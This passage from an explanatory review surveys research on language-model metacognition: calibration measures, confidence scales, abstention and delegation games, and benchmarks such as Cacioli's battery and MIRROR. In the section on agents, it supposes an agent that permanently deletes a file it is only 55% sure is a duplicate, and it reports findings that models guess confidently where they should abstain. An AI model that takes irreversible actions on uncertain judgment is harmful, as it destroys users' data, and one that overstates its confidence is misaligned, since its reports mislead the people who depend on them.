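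Rahnev also checked that the measures respond to poor confidence ratings. In a small share of trials, he lowered confidence in right answers by one point and raised it in wrong ones. In one dataset, meta-d' fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of trials and to 0.72 when he altered 6%. All 17 measures fell, which he takes as evidence that they are valid. This shows that the measures capture how informative confidence is, but not where it comes from.

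The M-ratio has several weaknesses that matter for tests of AI systems:

- It becomes unstable on very hard tasks, because d' is then close to 0 and the ratio divides by it. Rahnev recommends a d' above 1, or about 69% accuracy.
- It rises somewhat when people give higher confidence ratings in general.
- It changes from day to day. Even with 400 trials a day, its test-retest reliability was 0.42, compared with 0.84 for d', though this comes from one dataset of 70 people.
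- It applies to two-choice tasks, while many AI benchmarks have four options or open answers.

Low reliability is a problem for human baselines because random error spreads out people's scores, making a system well above the median appear to be at a lower percentile than it should.

None of Model B's 30 wrong answers has high confidence. An ideal observer would need an infinite d' to match this, so the model's meta-d' is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small number to each cell of the table that counts right and wrong answers at high and low confidence. If we treat the 100 questions as unbiased two-choice decisions, d' is 1.05. Adding 0.5 to each cell then gives a meta-d' of about 4.6 and an M-ratio of 4.4, while adding 0.1 gives an M-ratio of about 5.0, so the size of the score depends on an arbitrary correction.

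Model B's ratio of 4.4 does not mean that its confidence tracks its accuracy better than an ideal observer's would. The theory assumes equally hard two-choice questions, but Model B's questions seem to be a mix of 60 easy ones and 40 hard ones. Rahnev warns that mixing levels of difficulty inflates the ratio, and that values above 1 do not necessarily mean that confidence contains extra information. Model B also got only 10 of the 40 hard questions right, which would be worse than guessing on a real two-choice test.

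Strong models cause the opposite problem, because they make too few mistakes to analyze. If a model gets 98 of 100 questions right, AUROC depends on just two wrong answers. It is 1.0 if both have the lowest confidence, and 0.5 if one has the lowest and the other the highest. At that accuracy, an evaluator needs 5,000 questions to collect 100 mistakes. Rahnev excluded people with accuracy above 95% or below 60% because their scores can be unstable. Rahnev also excluded people who gave the same confidence rating on more than 85% of trials, which would exclude Model A. Harder questions produce more mistakes, but if they are too hard, d' approaches 0 and the ratio becomes unstable again.

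*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists alternatives that measure how much information confidence carries about whether an answer is right. An evaluator who hasn't seen Model B's confidence has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether a given answer is right, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Seeing the confidence removes 0.56 bits, or 63% of the uncertainty. Model A's confidence removes none. This calculation works with any number of answer options and needs no correction for empty cells, but accuracy still affects the result. At 98% accuracy, there are only 0.14 bits of uncertainty to remove, and the estimate still depends on a handful of mistakes.

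### Three ways to obtain a confidence level

All these measures require a confidence score for each answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups the scoring methods that need no extra training into three families. Evaluators can ask the model for a number (verbalized confidence), compute one from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer (token confidence), or ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. They can also skip the score and test whether the model withdraws its answer when given the chance, as Cacioli (2026) does in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*.

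Any chatbot can be asked to state its confidence as a number. However, according to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that most stated confidences are multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%. Asking a model for several guesses, each with its own probability, reduced the calibration error.

An answer usually consists of several tokens, so one common way to score token confidence is to take the geometric mean of their probabilities. For example, an answer with two tokens of probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This measures how likely the model is to write those words, which is not quite the same as how likely they are to be true. Some companies also don't let outsiders see the probabilities.

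The token score also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token score. When that text was the bare question, the token scores had an average AUROC of 0.568, below the 0.702 for stated confidence. When it was the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability, the AUROC rose to 0.757, above stated confidence. The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732.

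Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt. This is probably because a model given a bare question tends to begin a full sentence, so a short answer has a low probability even if the model would be right. Which method looked better changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only the clear cases. So the choice of prompt, which readers may never see, can determine whether a study finds a model's stated confidence better or worse than its token probabilities.

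Kim and Kang found problems with stated confidence too. When they gave models an answer and asked how likely it was to be right, the models barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones and tended to favor their own mistakes. The models' confidence in a correct answer also depended on how the answer was written.

With repeated sampling, an evaluator might ask a question ten times and, if seven answers agree, take 70% as the confidence. This takes ten times as much computation, and a model that has learned a common misconception can give the same wrong answer every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared this method with stated confidence and P(True), the probability that a model assigns to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. On 50 questions from GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, agreement had the highest rank correlation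 with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)). But stated confidence did better when the researchers dropped the least confident answers first and measured the errors that remained. With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance, and the paper concludes that none of the three is reliable enough on its own to decide when a model should decline to answer.

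With repeated sampling, evaluators must also choose again whether to test the whole system or the model alone, because a program outside the model counts the answers. A good score shows that users can predict the model's mistakes, but it doesn't show that the model can predict them.

### The effect of the scale

An evaluator who asks for confidence as a number also has to choose a scale. Dai and Wang gave six models questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values accounted for between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions, and answered 79% of those correctly.

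They then compared different confidence scales, using the six models and a seventh added for this test. A scale from 0 to 20 gave the best average M-ratio, 0.82, compared with 0.76 for 0 to 100 and 0.70 for 0 to 5. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 lowered every model's M-ratio because the ratings crowded near the top of the new range. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of one model's responses were outside the allowed range. Even a scale from 0 to 97 gave slightly lower scores than one from 0 to 100, which suggests that models are partly repeating familiar numbers.

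The evidence that the scale matters is stronger than the evidence that 0 to 20 is the best scale. Dai and Wang calculate d' from the models' confidence, whereas the standard method uses the answers, so their M-ratio doesn't correct for accuracy in the usual way. They also count confidence as high only above a fixed cutoff, such as 90% of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5 or 0 to 10, only the top value passes, while on a scale from 0 to 20 both 19 and 20 do. Some of the 0 to 20 scale's advantage may come from where the cutoff falls, and they leave an analysis without a single cutoff to future work. GPT-5.2 also got only 78% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, which is surprisingly low and may point to a fault in the prompts or grading.

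Other studies differ on how much the scale matters. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence was less stable when researchers changed the request for confidence, including its scale and wording, than when they changed the request for an answer (0.913 against 0.986 on the paper's stability measure). But *I-CALM* (2026) found consistent results across several confidence formats for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, on one set of factual questions. The effect may depend on the model, the questions or the formats.

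Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to use the same answer format, but Dai and Wang cite questionnaire research finding that people do best with five to seven options, far fewer than the 21 on a scale from 0 to 20. A format that suits one group may therefore put the other at a disadvantage, which could be mistaken for a difference in metacognition. Evaluators could check for this by giving both groups several scales and seeing whether the system's percentile among people stays the same.

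## What tests of confidence show about language models

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. According to Cacioli, the paper showed that language models can tell which questions they answer correctly. However, Liu and colleagues later reported that small models are overconfident on nearly every kind of task and large models are overconfident on difficult ones.

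Researchers have also started to ask whether a model's confidence reflects a judgment about itself or about the question. A model might be 99% sure of the capital of France and 30% sure of the population of a Norwegian village in 1850. Both figures may be well calibrated, but anyone who has used a few language models could have guessed them without testing this model. A test of self-knowledge has to separate the two kinds of judgment.

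### Withdrawing an answer

The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, which Cacioli published in April 2026, has 524 questions in six tasks, each adapted from research in psychology.

| Task | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 98 | work out what else a made-up word applies to |
| Metacognition | 90 | judge a claim true or false and give a confidence from 1 to 5 |
| Social cognition | 116 | decide whether "some students passed" is true if all of them did |
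| Attention | 60 | interpret an ambiguous passage after a leading context |
| Executive functions | 88 | pick the larger of 0.000999 and 0.00100 |
| Prospective regulation | 72 | choose to answer, ask for a hint or decline |

After each answer in the first five tasks, the model has to keep or withdraw the answer, and to bet or not bet that it is right. The main score is the withdraw delta:

Δ = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

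If a model withdraws 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, Δ is 30 points. A model that withdraws all or none of its answers scores 0.

Cacioli tested 20 models: three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), three sizes of GPT-5.4, four Gemini models (from 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro), three Gemma models from Google, four Qwen models from Alibaba, DeepSeek's V3.2 and R1, and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. The newest came out in early 2026, and R1 came out in January 2025.

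| Model | Average Δ (points) | Rank by Δ | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.4 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.6 | 2 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.9 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.0 | 8 | 17 |
| GLM-5 | 14.6 | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 80B Think | 1.5 | 18 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 | 19 | 6 |

Eight models had an average Δ of at least 15 points. Five others, the four Gemini models and Qwen 80B Think, kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although it had answered every question correctly on four of the five tasks. Cacioli leaves it out of the rankings and suggests that its long reasoning raised enough doubts to make it withdraw answers by default. The perfect scores could also point to a fault in the scoring, since DeepSeek R1 is one of the oldest models in the group.

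A model's accuracy on these tasks barely predicts how selectively it withdraws its answers. Cacioli calls the accuracy and Δ rankings "largely inverted", meaning that the most accurate models monitor themselves worst, but inverted rankings would produce a strong negative correlation. The same paper reports a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy and Δ and describes the two as approximately independent. Even among the 12 models in its ranking table, the rank correlation is only about −0.19.

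The ranking by Δ is unstable because accurate models make few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 86 of the 88 executive functions questions right, so its Δ of 93 points on that task depends on two wrong answers. That Δ is consistent with the model withdrawing both wrong answers and 6 of the 86 right ones. If it had kept one of the wrong answers, its average Δ would have dropped from 39.4 to about 29 points, and it would have ranked about fourth. GLM-5's Δ of 59 points on social cognition depends on five wrong answers. Cacioli cites both figures as evidence that monitoring varies between domains, as it does in people, but gave each question to each model only once, so chance could produce much of this variation.

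The meaning of a low Δ is also unclear. Cacioli interprets the Gemini models' behavior as consistent with monitoring without control, but a model that could not detect its errors would behave the same way. The sample questions attach no reward or penalty to keeping an answer, so the models may also differ in how they interpret the request. Cacioli concedes that the choice may measure response style as much as monitoring. Moving the cutoffs for the three groups by 5 points also changes the classification of 9 or 10 of the 20 models.

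The prospective regulation task gives full credit for a right answer without help, half credit for a right answer with a hint, and a quarter for declining to answer. If a hint guarantees a right answer, a model should answer without help whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Sonnet answered 71 of the 72 questions without help and, judging by its score, got about 65 of them right. With perfect self-knowledge, it would have taken hints on the six or so it got wrong and gained only about 3 points out of 72. Cacioli classes Sonnet as a model that monitors but does not regulate itself, but on such easy questions a sensible test-taker would also have answered nearly everything unaided.

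Some results don't depend on these choices. The learning task includes six trick questions, and 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one. No model scored above 75% on eight questions about the limits of its own knowledge. Larger models were not reliably better. On the metacognition task, Δ rose with size among the GPT-5.4 models, from 17 to 28 points, and stayed flat among the Gemma models. It fell among the Qwen models, but the largest Qwen model is a coding model, so it differs in more than size.

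### Judging the model or judging the question

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (May 2026), Moran and Whiting of the company Pareto AI tested whether a model's confidence contains anything specific to that model. They define individuated metacognition as the ability to judge one's own chances on a particular question, without attempting it, beyond what a signal shared by all models would explain.

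Researchers gave 20 models questions from six benchmarks covering facts, several academic subjects, legal contracts, mathematics and scientific programming. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) and included GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and models from Meta, Mistral and Qwen. Before each question, a model had to say, yes or no, whether it could answer correctly without extra help, such as a background passage. On most benchmarks, when a model answered correctly with the help, the researchers also asked whether it could have done so without it.

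Moran and Whiting next ran a factor analysis of the yes and no answers, treating each model as a variable. Ordinary correlations would mislead here because they depend on how often each model answers yes. If two models rank 100 questions identically by difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest 80 and the other only to the easiest 50, their answers correlate at just 0.5. The analysis therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each answer comes from a hidden continuous scale with a cutoff and estimates how strongly the hidden scales correlate. In this example, the tetrachoric correlation is 1.

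Moran and Whiting turned SQuAD, a reading test, into a test of general knowledge by removing the passages. One factor explained 55% of the variation in confidence on this test and 48% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Moran and Whiting conclude that on knowledge questions the models share a scale of difficulty and differ mainly in how readily they answer yes. The evidence is weaker on legal questions, where a second factor was almost as large as the first (31% against 36%). It is also weaker on mathematics and programming, where the data violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those factors as exploratory.

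A shared confidence scale would still be useful if it tracked which questions the models get right, but it does so mostly at the extremes. On SQuAD, the main factor in confidence correlated with the main factor in performance at 0.59. The correlation fell to 0.23 when the researchers kept only questions on which the models disagreed in both confidence and results.

Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs. If Claude answers yes when asked whether it can answer a question correctly and Gemini answers no, Claude should do better than Gemini on such questions, provided that each model's confidence reflects its own ability. They measured this relation with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when it is perfect. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics problems and 0.072 on MathBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. Even these small values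 don't show that the models can judge particular questions. A weak model that always answers no and a strong one that always answers yes will score well as a pair, because each is right about its general level. When the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, the relation vanished on every benchmark except MathBench.

They attribute the exception to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in text before answering. When asked whether they could solve a problem, these models often started solving it. The median τ was 0.129 in pairs of a reasoning model and an ordinary one, but it was not statistically significant in pairs of models of the same kind.

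The last comparison is the easiest to interpret. For each benchmark, Moran and Whiting picked one or two typical models and asked each the same yes-or-no question 20 times. They then compared how well two measures predicted the model's own success: its share of yes answers and the average judgment of all the models. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Benchmark | Model | Its own confidence | All models' confidence |
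|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The group predicted a model's success better than the model itself did, except on MMLU-Pro, where they tied. But averaging many judges' predictions reduces random error, so a group can predict better even when each member has some private knowledge. A stricter test would check whether adding a model's own confidence to the group's average improves the prediction. The typical models are also old, and most date from 2024 or early 2025.

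These results matter to a company that sends each question to the more confident of two models, or has people check only the answers a model gives with low confidence. If both models' confidence depends on how hard a question looks, choosing the more confident model gains little over always using the stronger one. Checking only low-confidence answers will catch mistakes on questions that look hard, but miss the model's particular mistakes on questions that look easy.

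Moran and Whiting's conclusion is firmer than their method allows. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a model that is 55% sure from one that is 95% sure, so their method could miss small private signals. Their definition also excludes any judgment that involves trying the problem. A student who closes the book and tries to recall a chapter is monitoring her own learning in the ordinary sense, but by their standard she would be solving the problem inline. The exclusion makes sense if the goal is to avoid making an attempt, but an attempt is a good source of confidence for a user who only wants a warning before a wrong answer.

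### Signs of private knowledge

Other studies did find knowledge specific to one model, though usually not much. *Looking Inward* (2025), by Felix Binder and colleagues, found that fine-tuned models could predict their own behavior better than external observers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was consistently more useful for predicting its behavior, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. Some of that advantage may come from the model's access to its own reasoning text, but Google's Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such text, had the advantage too.

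A language model's ability to predict its own behavior is different from its ability to predict whether its answers are correct. For example, a model can accurately report that it always chooses the cautious option without being able to predict whether that option is correct.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) deals with correctness and separates the two explanations more directly, by comparing questions about famous and obscure subjects. Across all the questions, the subject's fame correlated with stated confidence at 0.31. Nearly all of this came from the difference between the two groups, as models tended to give a confidence of 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among obscure subjects, the degree of fame made no difference, and models were slightly more confident about facts they had known when tested earlier (r = 0.134). This effect is real but explains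 only about 2% of the variation in confidence. The Claude models' confidence followed actual knowledge as closely as fame, while that of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed fame more closely.

Researchers often train a probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right, and treat success as a sign that the model has knowledge about itself. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) notes that a probe on a different model's activations may do just as well, because models tend to fail on the same questions. It recommends testing probes on questions where the models' results differ. By that standard, many earlier demonstrations that a probe can detect mistakes don't show whether it detects knowledge specific to the model.

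### Training a model to predict its accuracy

Some of this weakness might come from a lack of practice, since companies mostly train models to answer questions, not to judge how likely they are to be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026, *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy before answering. All ten are small models that anyone can download: two versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, two sizes of Ministral 3, Llama 2 7B (from 2023), Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's phi-4. Ministral 3 and Qwen3.5 are recent, but none of the ten is close to the size of a flagship model, so the results may not hold for flagship models.

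The five datasets were built from three sets of questions. MMLU-Pro and a set of generated arithmetic problems each had one version with 4 answer options and another with 10, and the medical questions in MedMCQA had 4 options. The researchers tested the models on whole topics, such as philosophy or ophthalmology, that they had kept out of the training data.

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on the test topics (r = 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but Yax and colleagues acknowledge that they measured confidence differently the second time. Before training, each model had to state a percentage in at most five tokens, without the chat format most of them are designed for. After training, the researchers read a number from a probe attached to the model. The training had also left the models unable to answer questions. The rise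 therefore reflects both the training and a better way of reading confidence, and it doesn't show that the untrained models had no information about their accuracy.

The more interesting result concerns what the trained models had learned to predict. For each question, Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the original model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how strongly it favors any one option:

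Consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are spread evenly, and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favored option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

On the medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B followed consistency more closely (r = 0.94) than accuracy (r = 0.81). It was far too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. On arithmetic, it followed accuracy more closely (r = 0.99) than consistency (r = 0.84).

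Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic topic was easy multiplication, and the models had trained on easy addition and harder multiplication. Ophthalmology is much less similar to the other medical topics. When models trained on arithmetic had to judge science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency instead. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the further the questions were from the training data (r = 0.49).

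They compare predicting accuracy on familiar topics to the way an outside observer learns from experience that someone is good at multiplication. They compare predicting consistency to looking inward, because the model uses a property of its own beliefs that is available for any question. Only the ability to predict consistency carried over to new topics. Users can get a similar signal without any training by asking a model the same question several times, but this also misses mistakes that the model makes consistently.

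This partly qualifies Moran and Whiting's result. How strongly a model favors one option is a property of that model, so the network contains some private signal even if its yes-or-no answer doesn't convey it. Yax and colleagues did not test whether one model's consistency also predicts another's success, so it is still unknown whether the signal differs enough between models to help choose between them.

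### Longer reasoning

Since 2022, the biggest change in how models answer has been long written reasoning. Cacioli's battery tested both an ordinary and a reasoning version of Qwen 80B. The reasoning version ranked 4th for accuracy and the ordinary version 12th, but the reasoning version had a Δ of 1.5 points, compared with 29.5 for the ordinary one. DeepSeek's V3.2, without extended reasoning, kept 97.8% of its answers on the metacognition task, while its reasoning model, R1, withdrew almost all of its answers. Neither reasoning model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

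Other studies point both ways.

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* | reasoning models instead of ordinary ones | stated confidence follows accuracy more closely |
| *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* | longer reasoning on tasks with several solutions | less overconfidence |
| *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* | larger reasoning budgets, mostly in small models | confidence rises more than accuracy |
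| *Free Energy Heuristics* | instructions to reason for longer | models notice fewer undecidable questions |

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that 91% of the confidence levels from ordinary models were multiples of 5, compared with 61% from reasoning models. This finer scale may explain some of the closer fit between reasoning models' confidence and their accuracy. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) asked models to find every solution to problems that had several. As the problems got harder, models that reasoned briefly found a smaller share of the solutions but stayed just as confident, while those that reasoned at length became less confident.

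*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) limits its claim to small models and to problems designed to mislead a step-by-step solver, and notes that the strength of its evidence varies with model size. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports a stronger result from Lacombe and colleagues, who found that with larger reasoning budgets, accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high. Liu and colleagues report that Sha and colleagues found long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at assessing themselves, and that Barkan and colleagues found reasoning models no better than others at predicting whether they would succeed.

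The experiment in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) has the clearest control. Some of its questions lacked the information needed to settle the answer, and models were supposed to recognize this. They did so 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, 66.5% with the shortest instructed reasoning and 62.1% with the longest, so most of the drop came from adding even a little instructed reasoning. The same instructions changed accuracy on ordinary questions by less than 2 points.

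These findings may be consistent. Working through a calculation gives a model new evidence about whether it can do the calculation, and Moran and Whiting's mathematics results suggest that reasoning models use this evidence. When a question has no answer, reasoning at length mostly produces reasons for some answer and makes the model more confident in it. No study in this group varied both the kind of question and the length of reasoning across the same large models, so this explanation is untested.

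Training may also contribute. Moran and Whiting point out that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns an average reward of 0.1, while admitting uncertainty earns 0, so this training favors guessing.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models on six benchmarks, and found that reasoning training consistently increased self-correction and admissions of uncertainty. But the admissions were often unrelated to whether the answer was right, or were more common when it was wrong. Well-calibrated confidence was among the strongest signs of a right answer, but the training mainly increased other behaviors. Readers who take phrases such as "wait, let me check" as evidence of good monitoring are therefore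 likely to overrate these models.

### Medical questions

In *Large language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot and colleagues (2025) tested models' self-knowledge in medicine, where mistakes can be dangerous. Their benchmark, MetaMedQA, consists of multiple-choice medical questions that include fictional concepts, malformed questions and altered answers, according to Liu and colleagues. A model has to notice when a question has no valid answer or lies beyond its knowledge. Griot and colleagues concluded that the models lacked this ability. The paper appeared in January 2025, so it does not cover models released since then.

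The test is more practical than asking for a confidence percentage, because a clinician needs to hear that something is wrong with the question. But it doesn't fully isolate metacognition. A model needs medical knowledge to detect that the right option is missing, so a failure may come from ignorance instead of poor monitoring. The fictional concepts are better evidence, since a model that explains a nonexistent disease has failed to detect its own lack of knowledge.

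In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a model's accuracy, expected calibration error and Brier score on medical questions all improved after distillation, which is training on reasoning written by another model, but more of its individual reasoning steps contained factual errors. The amount of hedging hardly changed. Hedged steps were still about 23 points more likely to be wrong than the others, compared with 25 before, so hedging still marked the weaker steps, but its frequency did not reflect the overall drop in reliability. A probe on the model's internal activations still predicted the wrong steps with an AUROC of about 0.82, though some of that came from a step's position in the text and other surface features.

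## Whether models act on their own uncertainty

A model can be 55% sure of something and act as if it were certain. In a chat, the user can read the stated confidence and check the answer. But companies also use models as agents, which carry out tasks in software with little supervision. An agent that is 55% sure a file is a duplicate may permanently delete it, even if its confidence is well calibrated.

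In Nelson and Narens's terms, this agent monitors well but fails at control. Measures such as expected calibration error and AUROC don't detect the failure because they compare confidence only with correctness, not with what the model does next. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, note that researchers usually test confidence on fixed sets of questions, even when they intend to use it in settings where models act. They compared the two settings and concluded that models' confidence does not align with their actions.

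### What a choice reveals

Economists have a similar problem with consumers, who may say that they want one thing and buy another. According to revealed preference theory, the purchase is better evidence. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* applies this idea to betting games in which a model can answer or abstain, with payoffs chosen so that its choice reveals its confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ and declining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average gain from answering is

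p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The cutoff is 50% when the penalty λ is 1, 75% when it is 3 and 90% when it is 9. An evaluator can therefore estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question with several penalties. If the model answers when the penalty is 3 but declines when it is 9, its choices imply a confidence between 75% and 90%.

This inference assumes that the model is trying to score points, calculates the cutoff correctly and is neutral about risk. Someone who minds losing a point twice as much as they enjoy winning one treats a penalty of 3 as 6, and won't answer below 86% confidence. A model that declines to answer at a stated confidence of 80% could be averse to risk, have miscalculated the cutoff or be less confident than it stated. A single bet cannot separate these explanations, but varying the penalty helps, because even a cautious player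 should decline more often as the penalty rises.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) compares models' choices with their stated confidence. Each model answers or abstains under a given penalty for wrong answers and states how sure it is. The researchers then calculate the score the model would have earned by answering only when its stated confidence was above the best cutoff. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 60 questions and gets 54 right, and states 50% on another 40 and gets 20 right. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, answering everything earns 74 − 78 = −4 points. Answering only the first 60 earns 54 − 18 = 36, a gain of 40 points with no new knowledge. The paper reports a gap of this kind between the models' actual and achievable scores.

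*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* seems to contradict this. The researchers first estimated each model's confidence without letting it abstain, then gave it that option. Confidence predicted abstention far better than surface features of the question. Directly changing the internal confidence signal also shifted abstention rates accordingly, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that confidence affects the decision to abstain. The models could also follow confidence cutoffs they were given.

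Both results can be true. A model that declines whenever its confidence is below 40% uses its confidence consistently, but with a penalty of 3 it loses points on average when it answers with confidence between 40% and 75%. Working out the 75% threshold from the payoffs, as *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* requires, is also harder than following an instruction to answer only above 75%.

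Kim and Kang warn that a confidence threshold developers choose under one prompt may not hold under another, and recommend validating it with the prompt users will get.

### Handing questions to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, measures models' confidence through their choices, without using penalties. The method comes from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence but can opt out of a hard trial. Each model first answers all the questions alone as a baseline. In the Delegate Game, it then sees a made-up record of a teammate's results on similar questions. For each question, the model either answers or passes the question to the teammate, with the goal of getting the team as many right answers as possible.

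The model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is higher than the teammate's accuracy. Attitude to risk matters much less here than in a bet, because a right answer is worth the same whoever gives it, and so is a wrong one. Suppose a model can correctly answer 50 questions out of 100 and has no chance on the rest, while its teammate gets 60% right. If the model hands over exactly the other 50, the team gets 50 + 30 = 80 right, more than either would alone.

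Ackerman tested models released from early 2024 to August 2025, including GPT-5 without extended reasoning and Claude Opus 4.1. The tests used 447 questions from the science benchmark GPQA and 500 from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. To separate self-knowledge from judgments about the question, Ackerman controlled for cues such as topic, length and GPQA's difficulty ratings. For some models, the controls also included the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

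After these controls, many models still passed more often on questions they had got wrong in the baseline test than on those they had got right. The relationship was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3, and few models showed it on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better. Baseline correctness is a crude measure of confidence, so Ackerman also used the entropy of the model's answer probabilities. With entropy, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

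Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than both of its members, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Some models were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, and the OpenAI models nearly always answered too many questions themselves. Several others misjudged which questions to delegate, handing over more of those that needed a numerical answer although they were better than average at these. On the questions they kept, models changed their baseline answer nearly 30% of the time, so their confidence may have changed too.

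The controls don't fully address Moran and Whiting's objection, since a model may still be responding to a sense of difficulty that all models share. Testing this would require adding the other models' choices to the controls.

### Avoiding one's earlier answer

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. The prompt does not show the earlier answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said.

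Models sometimes change an answer for no reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, in which the earlier response had supposedly been lost. The score is the increase in changed answers as a share of the largest possible increase:

score = (c_game − c_neutral) / (1 − c_neutral)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, it scores 0.3 / 0.8, or about 0.38. The best models changed only about half as many answers as they should have. That is oddly low, because a model with no access to its earlier answers would change 75% of them by picking one of four options at random.

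Models might also succeed without predicting themselves, for example by guessing, choosing implausible options or answering more randomly. Ackerman checked for all three in the models that reveal token probabilities. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these explained. GPT-4o Mini is a small model from 2024, so this ability does not simply grow with size. Ackerman suggests that OpenAI's training may be part of the reason. No people played either game, so it is unknown how well a typical adult would do.

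### MIRROR

Both games use ordinary exam questions. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) also tests whether models use their self-knowledge in tasks that resemble an agent's work. It has 5,000 multiple-choice questions in eight domains (arithmetic, spatial, temporal, linguistic, logical, social, factual and procedural) and 597 tasks that each combine two domains. Wang tested 16 models from eight developers, with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. The only leading proprietary model among them was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025.

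The benchmark has four levels.

| Level | What it tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | knowing how well one does in each domain | above chance, but overconfident |
| 1 | applying that knowledge to tasks that need the same skill less obviously | correlations of only 0.02 to 0.18 (11 models) |
| 2 | predicting success on tasks that combine two domains | average confidence above 73%, accuracy below 54%, for every model |
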